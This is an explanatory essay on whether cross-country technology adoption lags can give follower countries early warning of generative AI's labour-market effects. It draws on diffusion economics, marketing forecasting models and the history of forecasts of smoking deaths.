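# Cross-country adoption lags as early warnings of AI's effects on society

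## What an adoption lag is and when it can serve as a warning

An adoption lag is the number of years between the invention of a technology and its arrival in a particular country. Electricity, cars and telephones all reached some countries decades before others. Economists have compiled records of about a hundred technologies over two centuries to measure these lags, mostly to explain why some countries are rich and others poor. If a technology harms people in the countries that adopt it first, later adopters could also use the lag to learn from what happens there and prepare.

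Generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, code or images on request, gives governments a practical reason to study adoption lags. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that US employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. (A job's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that current AI could do or speed up. It does not measure job losses.) If AI caused that gap, a country whose firms have only begun to use chatbots might see the same fall in entry-level jobs five years later, a fall half as large, or none. It might also see the fall so soon that the American evidence came too late to help.

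The belief that late countries repeat the history of early ones is old. Marx took most of his evidence about factory labour in *Capital Volume One* from England, and in the 1867 preface he warned German readers not to comfort themselves that things were better at home, because the more industrial country shows the less developed one "the image of its own future". Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. He granted that Germany in the later nineteenth century had followed England's earlier path, but argued that a country that industrialises late may develop in a fundamentally different way because it is late. In a number of important cases, he argued, latecomers did differ, including in the speed of their industrial growth.

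Either man could be right about a given technology. To find out which, we first need to measure how far behind a country is, and a country can lag in more than one way.

### Arrival, spread and use

An adoption lag measures only how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention. If a machine invented in 1900 reaches one country in 1910 and another in 1935, their adoption lags are 10 and 35 years, and the second country trails the first by 25 years. The earlier adopter is called the lead country and the later one the follower.

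After it arrives, a technology usually spreads slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. Plotted against time, the share of users traces a stretched S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper of the UN's intellectual property agency, trace the measurement of such curves back to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 studied how farmers in American states took up hybrid corn seed. The standard formula is the logistic:

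Y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(b + r·t)))

Here Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, r sets the speed of adoption, and b shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption reaches half its ceiling in year −b/r, where the curve is steepest. If K = 80%, r = 0.5 and b = −5, adoption is 6% in year 5, 40% in year 10 and 74% in year 15.

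*Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the field by Comin and Mestieri (2014), collects several explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. People may learn about a technology only from those who already have it, so news travels slowly while users are few. Firms may differ in what the technology costs or earns them, and so find it worth buying at different times. Or firms may spend the early years experimenting with rival options and then copy whichever one the pioneers chose. Whatever the cause, observers abroad see little change in the lead country for years, and then most of the change happens within a decade.

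The logistic curve, however, counts only adopters, so a company where one clerk has a computer counts the same as a company where everyone does. Economists therefore also measure intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to advanced economies. For example, the number of credit card transactions per head is the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder, and a count of adopters captures only the share. In Comin and Mestieri's survey, the logistic curve is a poor fit for measures that include intensity in 53% of the 3,921 combinations of technology and country that allow a test. The most common reason is that the ceiling on use kept rising.

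Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, plotted the use of a technology relative to GDP over time and found that different countries' curves have similar shapes but different positions. A country's curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country uses it less.

The usage lag combines both of these into a single number of years. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) defines it as the number of years since the United States last used a technology as much as the follower does now. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a usage lag of 13 years. Uruguay's electricity output per head in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, a lag of 41 years. The method needs a long historical record only for the lead country, and it puts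 tractors and telephones on the same scale. The lag can be large even in a country that already has a technology, because it depends on how much the country uses it. This answers an objection from the economist David Weil, who doubted that technology lags could be very large, since producers in India already use computers and mobile phones.

Fink and colleagues report that Vietnam reached the United States' 1980 level of computer use in 1994, a usage lag of 14 years. They describe this level as computers per head, but their curves plot computers relative to GDP. This makes the lag look shorter, because a poor country needs few machines to match a rich country's ratio. Measured per head, Vietnam must have been more than 14 years behind. In the earlier draft by Comin and Mestieri, the horizontal distance between the American and Vietnamese computer curves is 11 years, which is how they measure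 the gap in arrival. The usage lag should be longer than the arrival gap, because a curve that is lower as well as later takes more time to reach any given level.

Adoption lags are usually measured against the United States, but it does not always lead. Comin and colleagues found that in 2002, people in 32 of the 145 countries with data used mobile phones more than Americans did. Researchers therefore have to identify the leader separately for each technology, and it may be a poor country.

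A usage lag can also change while the gap in arrival stays the same. For example, a follower might adopt at the same speed as the lead country in the invented example, but reach its halfway point five years later and level off at 40% instead of 80%. In year 15 the follower is at 20%, a level the lead country passed shortly before year 8, so the usage lag is about 7 years. The lag grows to 15 years by year 25 and 25 years by year 35, because once the follower's usage levels off, each year adds another year to the lag. If the harm in the lead country appeared only when 60% of people used the technology, it will never reach this follower by that route, because the follower's usage will never go above 40%.

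### Four conditions for a warning

The lead country's experience can serve as a warning only if the lag is long and predictable, somebody detects the effect early in the lead country, the effect transfers to the follower, and the follower can act. Economists who try to forecast banking crises face similar requirements. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, holds that an indicator must not only precede a crisis but also give a stable signal at a time when policymakers can use it.

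To serve as a warning, an adoption lag must be long enough to give a government time to act. It must also be predictable, which people tend to forget. A government that knows it is 10 years behind can plan for that, but one that could be anywhere from 3 to 17 years behind has to prepare as if it had 3 years or risk being unprepared. Past averages are an uncertain guide because adoption lags have shortened a great deal over two centuries.

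Early detection depends more on the lead country's record-keeping than on the technology. Marx relied on England partly because it had factory inspectors, public health reporters and commissions of inquiry with real powers, whereas Germany's social statistics were, in his words, "wretchedly compiled". The United States has fairly good records for tracking AI's effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap for young workers in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, using records from ADP, a large payroll company. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks the same kind of data, on the reasoning that some groups of workers can provide a leading indicator for the wider economy. Showing that AI caused a gap takes longer than noticing it, and a cautious follower country will want evidence of both the gap and its cause.

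Transfer means that an effect seen in the lead country also appears in the follower, with the same sign and a similar size. Marx described a case where the size differed. He wrote that where factory production had fully taken hold in Germany, conditions were much worse than in England, even though the machines were the same, because Germany had no equivalent of the English Factory Acts. The effect can also be smaller in the follower if it has protections that the lead country lacked. Getting the sign wrong is more dangerous, because a government that prepares for job losses and then faces a labour shortage will have made the shortage worse.

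Another reason to doubt transfer, similar to Gerschenkron's, is that the follower reaches the lead country's old level of use with a newer version of the technology. A country that reaches the 2025 American rate of chatbot use in 2030 will be using 2030 chatbots, which may have very different capabilities from those Americans used in 2025.

The follower also has to act on the warning. Marx thought it could. He wrote in the same preface that a nation "can and should learn from others", and that although it cannot skip the phases of its development, it can shorten the pains. But useful measures take time, and a late one may be worse than none. Coudert and Idier (2017) faced this problem with the extra capital that regulators can make banks build up during a boom. The requirement takes a while to affect lending, and if it comes just before a crisis, it puts pressure on banks at the worst moment.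 They concluded that a forecast needs a horizon of at least one to three years.

In a passage quoted in the Brookings paper *Fiscal Monetary Activism*, Milton Friedman criticized attempts to steer the economy and distinguished three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. A country that watches an earlier adopter for warnings faces all three, so its response time runs until its measures take effect. If a law changes nothing for four years after it passes, those four years count as part of the response time.

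### How much time is left

We can combine these delays in one sum. Year 0 is the year when the lead country reaches the level of use that sets off the effect. U is the follower's usage lag, C is the time it takes to detect and confirm the effect in the lead country, and R is the time the follower needs to act, counted until its measures work. The delay between reaching that level of use and feeling the effect is d in the lead country and d′ in the follower.

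The effect begins in the lead country in year d. Researchers confirm it in year d + C, and if the follower starts at once its measures work from year d + C + R. Meanwhile the follower reaches the same level of use in year U and feels the effect in year U + d′. The time to spare is the difference:

usable warning time = (U + d′) − (d + C + R) = U − C − R + (d′ − d)

If the effect follows adoption after the same delay in both countries, d′ − d is zero, leaving the follower's usage lag minus the time to detect and confirm the effect and the time to act. An effect that takes 20 years to appear therefore gives no more warning than one that takes 2, because the longer delay postpones the effect equally in both countries.

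This example uses invented round numbers. The usage lag is 10 years, detection and confirmation take 3, and action takes 5. In the lead country, the effect appears 4 years after use reaches the critical level. The columns differ only in the follower's own delay.

| Event | Follower's delay 4 years | Follower's delay 1 year | Follower's delay 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead country reaches the critical level of use | Year 0 | Year 0 | Year 0 |
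| Effect begins in the lead country | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Researchers confirm the effect | Year 7 | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| Follower reaches the critical level of use | Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| Follower's measures begin to work | Year 12 | Year 12 | Year 12 |
| Effect begins in the follower | Year 14 | Year 11 | Year 17 |
| Usable warning time | 2 years | −1 year | 5 years |

If the delay between adoption and its effects is the same in both countries, a 10-year lag leaves 2 years of usable warning. If the follower's delay is 1 year instead of 4, the measures come a year too late. This might happen if the follower imports a mature version of the technology along with consultants who know how to reorganise a firm around it. If the follower's delay is 7 years, perhaps because firms are slow to change how they work, it has 5 years of usable warning.

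The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the usage lag. When the confirmation comes in year 7, the follower has not yet reached the critical level of use, so researchers can only measure how far behind it is at some lower level. Using a lag of 10 years assumes that the lag will hold for another 3. If the follower speeds up and reaches the critical level in year 7, its warning time falls from 2 years to minus 1.

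A government that acts on the first signs of an effect, say after 1 year instead of waiting 3 years for firm evidence, gains 2 years but is more likely to prepare for something that never happens. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the measure. If the alarm is false, improving unemployment statistics does little harm, while banning a useful technology does a lot.

This reasoning assumes that the follower country's own use of the technology determines when the effect arrives, which isn't always true. If a London firm replaces its contractors in Manila with a chatbot, the Philippines loses those jobs however little AI is used there. The usage lag doesn't delay that kind of loss, so the usable warning time is negative from the start.

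## How stable adoption lags have been over two centuries

A government that wants to use its adoption lag as a warning has to estimate how long the lag will last, and the lags for earlier technologies are a poor guide. In economists' records, which go back to the cotton-spinning machinery of 1779, countries mostly adopt technologies in the same order, with some famous exceptions. But the gap between the earliest and latest adopters has shrunk from more than a century to less than a decade, and a trend line fitted to older technologies predicts lags for mobile networks that are far too long.

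### How economists estimate a lag

Few countries recorded the year when someone there first ran a steamship or a tractor. The available records are usually annual totals, such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of tractors, which often begin decades after the technology arrived. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the year of arrival from how such totals changed over time, and later researchers have built on their method.

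Their model treats a technology as a stream of improved versions. Use grows quickly at first, when a country has only a few versions and each new one adds a lot, then more slowly as each further version adds less. If two countries' records cover the same years, and use is still climbing steeply in one but has flattened in the other, the first probably adopted later, after allowing for income.

With their assumed constants filled in, the equation they fitted is

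ln(use) = a + ln(GDP) + b·t + c·[0.3·ln(t − T) − 0.7·ln(GDP per head)]

Here t is the calendar year and T is the year of arrival, which is the invention year plus the adoption lag. For a given technology, b and c are the same in every country, but a differs. The lag affects the curve's slope only through ln(t − T). That term rises by about 0.1 a year ten years after arrival and by about 0.02 a year fifty years after, so a late arrival makes the curve steeper, but the effect fades. Weak use lowers a, which moves the whole curve down without changing its slope. Researchers can therefore tell a country that adopted a technology late from one that uses little of it.

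Comin and Hobijn dated the invention of steam and motor ships from an American steamboat patent of 1788. They estimated that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959, which gives adoption lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The arrival dates are the start dates that best fit each country's tonnage curve, rather than recorded arrivals. Japan had a bigger fleet than Argentina, but its tonnage rose more steeply over the same period, so the method gives it a later start. The fit can be poor. The equation explains only 14% of the variation in Japanese tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole fleet and the model doesn't account for that.

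Comin and Mestieri then estimated the intensity of use from a, the level of the curve. They removed the part of each country's a that was due to a late start, then compared the result with the average for 17 advanced economies that they call Western (the group includes Japan). They estimated b and c from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and assumed that every other country shared them. This assumption would be wrong if technologies spread along differently shaped curves in poor countries. When they let c vary by country, the data were compatible with the shared value in 94% of cases, and the new lags had a correlation of over 0.9 with the old ones.

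But the method often fails. Researchers discard an estimate if it puts the arrival more than about ten years before the invention, or if the margin of error is too wide. Fink and colleagues, who updated the data in 2026, kept 1,275 of their 2,233 estimates (57%), including 49 of 139 for telephones and 20 of 117 for fertiliser. Comin and Hobijn found three main causes of failure: noisy records, records that begin long after the technology arrived, and curves that bend the wrong way, as in some African countries that went through decolonisation or civil war. Researchers discard many estimates for old, slow-spreading technologies in poor countries, and Comin and Hobijn suspected that this makes those countries' lags look shorter than they were.

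### Arrival converged and use diverged

Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 42 years. Lags were shorter for newer technologies, falling with each later year of invention by about 0.8% in Western countries and 1.1% elsewhere. The faster decline outside the West closed most of the gap in arrival times over two centuries.

Intensity of use, by contrast, diverged. Use in the rest of the world, relative to the Western level, fell by 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented. On the trend line, non-Western use is 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and 26% for one invented in 1970. Seven other versions of the estimate, including one that divided countries into five income groups instead of two, gave declines of between 0.4% and 0.9% a year.

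Fink and colleagues added electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network, for a total of 31 technologies. The average adoption lag is 41 years. They put developing economies' intensity of use at 53% of the advanced level, but that average includes the advanced economies. Without them, it is about 43%. They too found divergence, at 0.3% a year, for technologies invented before 1990, but the gap in intensity narrowed by 1.2% a year for those invented later.

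If that reversal were general, poor countries would now be catching up in use as well as in arrival. But the post-1990 group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, which are measured by the number of people who live within range of a signal, including those who own no phone. For the internet, which is measured by the number of users, the average country in Fink and colleagues' study has an intensity of 44% of the advanced level.

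Many countries have used new technologies so little after adopting them that their usage has lagged by many years. Comin and colleagues found that in 1990, 70 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per head than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Model T. In 2002, 51 of 123 countries had fewer internet users per head than the United States had at any time since 1993, when web browsers appeared. These countries were at least nine years behind in use, although the internet had reached the average country only six years after its invention.

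Low use delays only the effects that need many users. Effects that need only a few, such as telephone fraud, can appear as soon as the technology does.

### The lag is longer than the head start

Adoption lags are measured from a technology's invention, and even the lead country took time to adopt, so an average lag of 41 years does not mean 41 years of warning. The gap between early and late adopters is a more useful measure of warning time. This table shows that gap for each technology, using Fink and colleagues' estimates for the countries at the 10th and 90th percentiles.

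| Technology | Invention | Average lag (years) | Early country (years) | Late country (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 | 171 | 136 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 | 1 | 92 | 91 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 | 71 | 52 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 | 66 | 54 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 | 65 | 26 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 | 38 | 2 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
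| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

Electric cars have an average lag of 37 years, but the gap between the early country and the late one is only 2 years. Fink and colleagues date the invention to a General Motors prototype of 1973, and few electric cars were sold anywhere for decades afterward. They date solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954, but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway. Much of the difference between the average lags of these technologies is therefore the time it took to turn a laboratory device into a product. Choosing a different invention date would not change the gap between countries, because it would shift every country's lag by the same amount.

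For computers, mobile phones, the internet and mobile networks, the gap between countries has stayed at 5 to 8 years since the 1970s, even as the average lag fell from 14 years to 2. This is the most stable figure in the data, but it is rough. The method can be off by several years (the table has 4G reaching one country a year before it was invented), and such errors make the gap look wider than it is. The data also leave out countries with no usable records, some of which probably adopted very late, and this makes the gap look narrower.

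Even so, a gap of 5 to 8 years is short. In the earlier hypothetical warning, confirming the effect took 3 years and acting on it took 5, which would use up the whole gap. A late country would then have time to spare only if its low intensity of use delayed the effect further.

### How well a country's record predicts its next lag

Fink and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in adoption lags comes from the country and how much from the technology. In their table of results, country alone explains 28%, technology alone explains 58%, and the two together explain 72%. Neither explains the remaining 28%, which their text wrongly describes as overlap between the two. This unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 19 years, although the old technologies with very long lags probably account for much of that.

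A forecaster can't explain the full 72% for a new technology, because nobody knows its typical lag until it has spread. At the start, the forecaster has only the country's record, which explains 28%. With 15 technologies, Comin and Hobijn had explained 83% of the variation using country and technology together. The lags were harder to explain with more technologies and more recent ones.

A country's record predicts its rank much better. Comin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.79 between usage lags across ten technologies. Countries that trailed the United States most in electricity in 1950 also tended to trail it most in internet use (correlation 0.81) and personal computers (0.82) in 2002.

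A country's rank in adoption is more stable than its lag in years because lags have shrunk overall. According to Comin and Hobijn, Sub-Saharan Africa adopted steam and motor ships 24 years later than the average country, the telegraph 30 years later and air freight 33 years later. For the newest technologies in their data, it was 1 to 2 years behind the average. The region was late every time, but a prediction of its mobile phone lag based on its telegraph lag would have been wrong by more than 25 years.

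Countries' ranks in adoption speed have also changed a lot. Japan adopted steam and motor ships with a 113-year lag, which was typical of Latin America at the time. By the middle of the twentieth century, it was adopting the basic oxygen process for steelmaking 5 years sooner than other rich countries. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often adopted pre-1950 technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted post-1950 ones about as fast as rich countries. In 2002, Singapore had more internet users per head than the United States. Latin America adopted technologies faster than the average country before 1950 but has adopted them more slowly since.

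In every case of catching up, the country's economy was growing very fast as its rank changed, so a follower that is growing quickly should expect less warning than its past adoption lags imply.

### Testing the old trend on newer technologies

A forecaster could also use the trend across technologies. Fink and colleagues fitted a line to the technologies invented before 1990:

ln(lag) = 4.255 − 0.00923 × (invention year − 1820)

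On this line, lags halve about every 75 years. The line is fitted only to technologies invented by 1990, so we can test it on the three mobile networks that came later. The table also includes four older technologies that were used to fit the line.

| Technology | Invention | Lag from the trend (years) | Average estimated lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 20 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 17 | 37 |
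| Personal computers | 1973 | 17 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 16 | 6 |
| 2G (not used in the fit) | 1991 | 15 | 8 |
| 3G (not used in the fit) | 2001 | 13 | 7 |
| 4G (not used in the fit) | 2009 | 12 | 2 |

The trend overestimates the lags for all three mobile networks by 6 to 10 years. If anything, this slightly understates the error, because a line fitted to logarithms gives a typical lag that is usually below the average. Among the older technologies, the trend overestimates the lag by 10 years for the internet and underestimates it by 36 years for solar power. Solar power and electric cars needed decades of falling costs before they were worth buying, and a line based only on the invention date cannot account for that.

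The choice of trend matters most for recent inventions. For a technology invented in 2022, the pre-1990 trend gives a lag of about 11 years. Fink and colleagues also fitted a trend to post-1990 technologies, in which lags halve every 12 years, and it gives a lag of about 1.6 years. ChatGPT, released in 2022, looks closer to the shorter forecast, since the American share of its traffic fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% within a month.

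But the post-1990 line is weak evidence. It rests on 90 estimates for three generations of the same technology, and an operator that already has masts and customers can upgrade to 4G much faster than a country can build its first telephone system. Only 23 of the 110 estimates for 2G passed the quality test, perhaps because the 2G data begin in 2000, nine years after the launch. The line also has too few advanced economies, with only 12 estimates, to say much about whether rich and poor countries are still converging. (On those 12, rich countries' lags fell faster.)

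Newer technologies also seem to spread faster than they do because the data end in 2023 and don't yet include their late adopters. A country that gets 4G 20 years after its invention, for example, cannot appear in the data yet. Comin and colleagues made the same point about usage lags in 2006. They wrote that computers and mobile phones had small lags, but that it was too early to tell whether this would last, because a young technology has not existed long enough for a large lag to develop.

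Extending any of these lines far enough produces nonsense. Comin and Hobijn found that lags fell by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, both before and after 1950. At that rate, the internet's 6-year lag would shrink to zero for anything invented after about 1997, and they conceded that the trend "cannot go on forever". Fink and colleagues fitted separate lines for advanced and developing economies, using technologies of all dates. Their lines give lags of 39 years in advanced economies and 94 in developing ones for an invention of 1820, 23 and 35 years for 1900, and 16 and 19 years for 1950. The lines cross at 1980, after which they imply that poor countries would adopt new technologies before rich ones.

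Based on the past trend, the lag for a new digital technology will probably be shorter than the average for earlier technologies. A government that planned on the historical average, or even on the long-run decline continuing, would have overestimated how much time it had to prepare for every digital technology since the internet.

### Forecasting sales from lead countries

Companies want to forecast how a product will spread in a country before they launch it there. They have usually assumed that it will spread as it did elsewhere. *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns* was an early attempt in marketing research to improve on this assumption by estimating a country's likely pattern of adoption before a company enters its market.

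Most of this research uses the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969. Among eventual buyers who do not yet have a product, the share who buy it in a given year is p + q·F, where F is the share of all eventual buyers who already have it. The coefficient p represents outside influences such as advertising, and q represents the influence of earlier buyers. The ceiling is the number of people who will ever buy. Forecasting sales in a new country means guessing p, q and the ceiling before there is local data.

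Talukdar, Sudhir and Ainslie (2002), in *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries*, fitted the model to six products in 31 countries with 60% of the world's population. The average ceiling was 17% of potential buyers in developing countries and 52% in developed ones. Sales peaked after 19.3 years in developing countries and 16.3 in developed ones. Diffusion research has found that products tend to spread faster in countries that get them later, which would shorten a follower's usage lag after arrival. Developing countries in this study were still slower.

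They also found that a country's experience with other products was more useful for forecasting the ceiling, while the same product's record in countries that got it earlier was more useful for forecasting the speed. A follower can therefore learn from the lead country roughly how fast a technology will spread, but its own history is a better guide to how far.

Talukdar and colleagues report that combining the data from all products and countries led to "substantial improvements in prediction accuracy". The gains were largest in the first years after a launch, when a company has little local data and most needs a forecast. That is encouraging for early warning, though the improved forecasts may still be poor.

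Countries also influence each other, which makes it harder to use one country to forecast the next. If people buy a product partly because they have seen foreigners using it, fast adoption in the lead country will shorten the follower's lag. Hartman, Mallick and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Cross-Country Influence Dynamics in New Product Diffusions*, extended the older models to study influence between countries for seven consumer durables in 31 countries.

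*Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series* forecasts how many people will try a new brand in its first year by multiplying the number who try it in the first 13 weeks by a factor calculated from launches in other markets. On 34 new datasets, the method's average percentage error was 43% lower than that of the most accurate marketing model. If the marketing model was typically wrong by 20%, this method would be wrong by about 11%. But the forecast covers only the first year and needs 13 weeks of local sales, so a government using it for a harmful technology would get the forecast after the technology had arrived.

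## Cigarettes and the forecast of lung cancer

Marketing researchers try to predict how many people in another country will buy a product. Epidemiologists tried the harder task of predicting, decades ahead, how many people smoking would kill in other countries, based on the countries that took it up first. They published their main forecasts in the 1990s, so we can check them against about thirty years of later data. Few forecasts of a product's harm abroad have been tested for so long.

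### The four-stage model

In 1994 Alan Lopez, Neil Collishaw and Tapani Piha, three experts at the World Health Organization (WHO), published a model of the cigarette epidemic in the journal *Tobacco Control*. It divides the epidemic in each country into four 25-year stages. Men take up smoking before women, and deaths follow decades after smoking because lung cancer and many other diseases caused by smoking develop slowly. The figures in this table come from the history of the model in Reubi (2016), *Modernisation, smoking and chronic disease*.

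| Stage | Men who smoke | Women who smoke | Deaths from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Rises to 15% | Very few | None visible yet |
| II | Peaks at 60% | Rises above 30% | Men's deaths start to rise |
| III | Falls to about 40% | Levels off near 40%, then falls | Men's reach 30% of all male deaths; women's start to rise |
| IV | Keeps falling | Keeps falling | Men's slowly fall; women's reach 20% of all female deaths |

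Death rates are misleading for most of this century. Smoking looks harmless in Stage I because it has killed almost nobody yet. In Stage III, deaths rise while smoking falls, so effective policies against smoking appear to be failing.

Reubi traces the model mainly to American and British data, while *The model multiple* (Fraser, Reubi and Cochrane, 2024) lists the United States, Australia and Finland. On either account, the evidence came from a few rich countries and was used to advise poorer ones. Lopez and his colleagues placed much of sub-Saharan Africa in Stage I, and China, Japan, Latin America and North Africa in Stage II. They argued that these countries could still avoid the later stages because they already knew the harms of smoking.

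### Where the pattern held

In 2012 Thun, Peto, Lopez and colleagues checked the model against deaths since 1950 in 41 rich and middle-income countries, in *Stages of the cigarette epidemic on entering its second century*. Lopez had helped develop the model, so the check was not fully independent. In developed countries smoking had kept falling, though more slowly than the model implied. Over the previous 20 years, smoking's share of deaths had fallen among men and had risen or levelled off among women, as the model predicts for Stage IV.

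Wensink, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Progression of the smoking epidemic in high-income regions*, found the same order of events in 17 rich countries between 1950 and 2015. Women's deaths from smoking rose later than men's (about 30 years later in North America) and peaked later and lower. But this was an easy test, because the 17 countries include the ones that supplied the model's data, and the researchers left out Japan for its atypical smoking history.

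The size of the harm varied more between countries than its timing did. In *Recent trends and future directions for lung cancer mortality in Europe*, Brennan and Bray (2002) found that men's lung cancer death rates were generally falling across 20 European countries. But Hungary's rate had reached 76.7 per 100,000 by 1998, higher than any other country had ever recorded, and they expected it to rise further.

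### Where it failed

The model failed in Africa, where it got both the starting level and the direction of smoking wrong. On its timetable, 15% of African men smoked in the early 1990s and about 65% should smoke now. WHO estimates collected by Fraser and colleagues show a fall from 40% of men in the late 1970s to 25% in the late 1990s and 17% in the late 2010s. Much of this fall came before any international treaty on tobacco, so tobacco control cannot be the whole explanation. Forecasters still expected smoking to rise. Two researchers in Cape Town used an updated version of the model to project that, without new policies, the number of smokers in Africa would grow from 77 million to 572 million by 2100.

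The model also failed for women in most poorer countries. Thun and colleagues concluded that it seems to work for men in developing countries but cannot predict whether or when women there will start smoking in large numbers. They proposed separate stages for each sex. In 2022, according to *Sex disparities in current cigarette smoking prevalence*, smoking was less common among women than men in all 39 African countries studied, by 3 percentage points in Ghana and 36 in Lesotho.

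In China, women's smoking fell while men's rose. *Contrasting male and female trends in tobacco-attributed mortality in China* (Chen, Peto and colleagues, 2015) found that 10% of women born in the 1930s had smoked, but only 1% of those born since 1960. The differences between countries have no settled explanation. An analysis of 74 countries found that women smoke more, relative to men, where they have more economic and political power. *The low prevalence of female smoking in the developing world* tests a rival idea, that women who have many children avoid tobacco to protect the foetus. If the first explanation is right, women in poorer countries may yet start smoking as they gain power, and the model is early instead of wrong. The experience of rich countries alone can't show whether it is early or wrong.

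### A forecast for China

The forecast for Chinese men did much better. *Three million tobacco deaths a year in China* (1998), a release from Oxford University's Clinical Trial Service Unit, compared cigarette use in China and America. Chinese men smoked an average of 1 cigarette a day in 1952, 4 in 1972 and 10 in 1992. American adults had smoked those amounts in 1910, 1930 and 1950, a usage lag of 42 years at all three levels. The American figures include women, who smoked less, so Chinese men were even further behind American men.

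In *Emerging tobacco hazards in China*, the research behind the release, Liu, Peto and colleagues interviewed the families of a million people who had died in 1986–88. They compared the smoking habits of people who had died of cancer, lung disease or vascular disease with those of people who had died of other causes. They estimated that tobacco would kill one in four smokers at the death rates of the time, and predicted that this proportion would roughly double as the epidemic grew, because most of the men then dying had not started smoking cigarettes heavily in their youth.

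Chen and colleagues later had the data to check. Epidemiologists compare the death rate of smokers with that of similar people who have never smoked. If the ratio is RR, and smoking causes the whole difference, the share of smokers' deaths that smoking causes is

(RR − 1) / RR

Among urban men who had started smoking before 20, as most young Chinese men now do, the relative risk of death was 1.98 around 2010. Smoking therefore caused about half of the deaths in this group (0.98 / 1.98), as Liu and colleagues had predicted. The relative risk for all urban smokers rose from 1.32 to 1.65 in the 15 years between two large surveys. Chinese data from the early 1990s, taken at face value, would have understated the danger to young smokers by half. The older epidemics in the West showed how much further the risk could rise.

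The forecast of total deaths from smoking also looks accurate. CTSU expected 1 million deaths a year before 2010 and 2 million by about 2025. (The summary in its release put the first million around 2000, but the detailed findings give 0.8 million for that year.) Chen and colleagues estimated 970,000 deaths for 2010. In *The disease burden attributable to tobacco use in China and its provinces*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated 2.01 million for 2023, with a range of 1.66 to 2.47 million.

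This match is partly luck. Yu and colleagues used figures from the Global Burden of Disease project, whose methods tend to give higher counts for China. *Trends in Disease Burden Attributable to Tobacco in China, 1990–2017*, which uses an earlier edition of those figures, reports 199 tobacco deaths per 100,000 men in 1990. With nearly 600 million men, that is over a million deaths, about twice what Liu and colleagues estimated for men that year (though it includes deaths from secondhand smoke). If the higher count is right, deaths started higher and grew more slowly than the forecasters thought. Chen and colleagues, who included some of the original forecasters, had postponed the 2 million mark to 2030.

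The worldwide forecast was less accurate. In 1995 Lopez and his colleagues predicted that tobacco would kill 10 million people a year by 2020, but *Global, Regional, and National Burden of Smoking-Related Diseases* estimates that smoking killed 6.2 million in 2021, about 40% below the forecast. Fewer people smoke than the forecasters assumed. *Spatial, temporal, and demographic patterns in prevalence of smoking tobacco use* shows that the share of men who smoke has fallen by 27.5% since 1990, and the share of women by 37.7%. But this decline cannot explain the whole gap, because CTSU had calculated that even halving cigarette consumption per adult by 2020 would prevent only about a third of that year's deaths.

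### Why it worked for Chinese men

Cigarettes in China were much the same as those in the West, but older Chinese smokers had often started late or smoked pipes, and their risk of lung cancer was well below that of Western smokers. As more men smoked manufactured cigarettes from their youth, their risk moved towards the Western level.

Smoking's biological effects were also similar across countries, though less so than the total number of deaths suggests. In China, 45% of the deaths that Liu and colleagues attributed to tobacco were from chronic lung disease and only 15% from lung cancer. In many Western countries, heart disease and other vascular diseases used to be the biggest killers of smokers. According to CTSU, smoking mostly multiplies the diseases that are already common in a country, and Chinese non-smokers already had high rates of lung disease, so a Chinese health ministry that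 planned its hospitals around the American pattern would have prepared for the wrong illnesses.

A country that adopts later may learn more from a lead country that resembles it. Cigarette consumption peaked in Hong Kong in the early 1970s, about 20 years before mainland China. *Hong Kong tobacco deaths presage vast China epidemic*, in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, reported that tobacco caused about 33% of deaths among Hong Kong men aged 35 to 69, compared with 32% in the European Union. This weakened the common belief that smoking might kill Westerners but few Chinese people.

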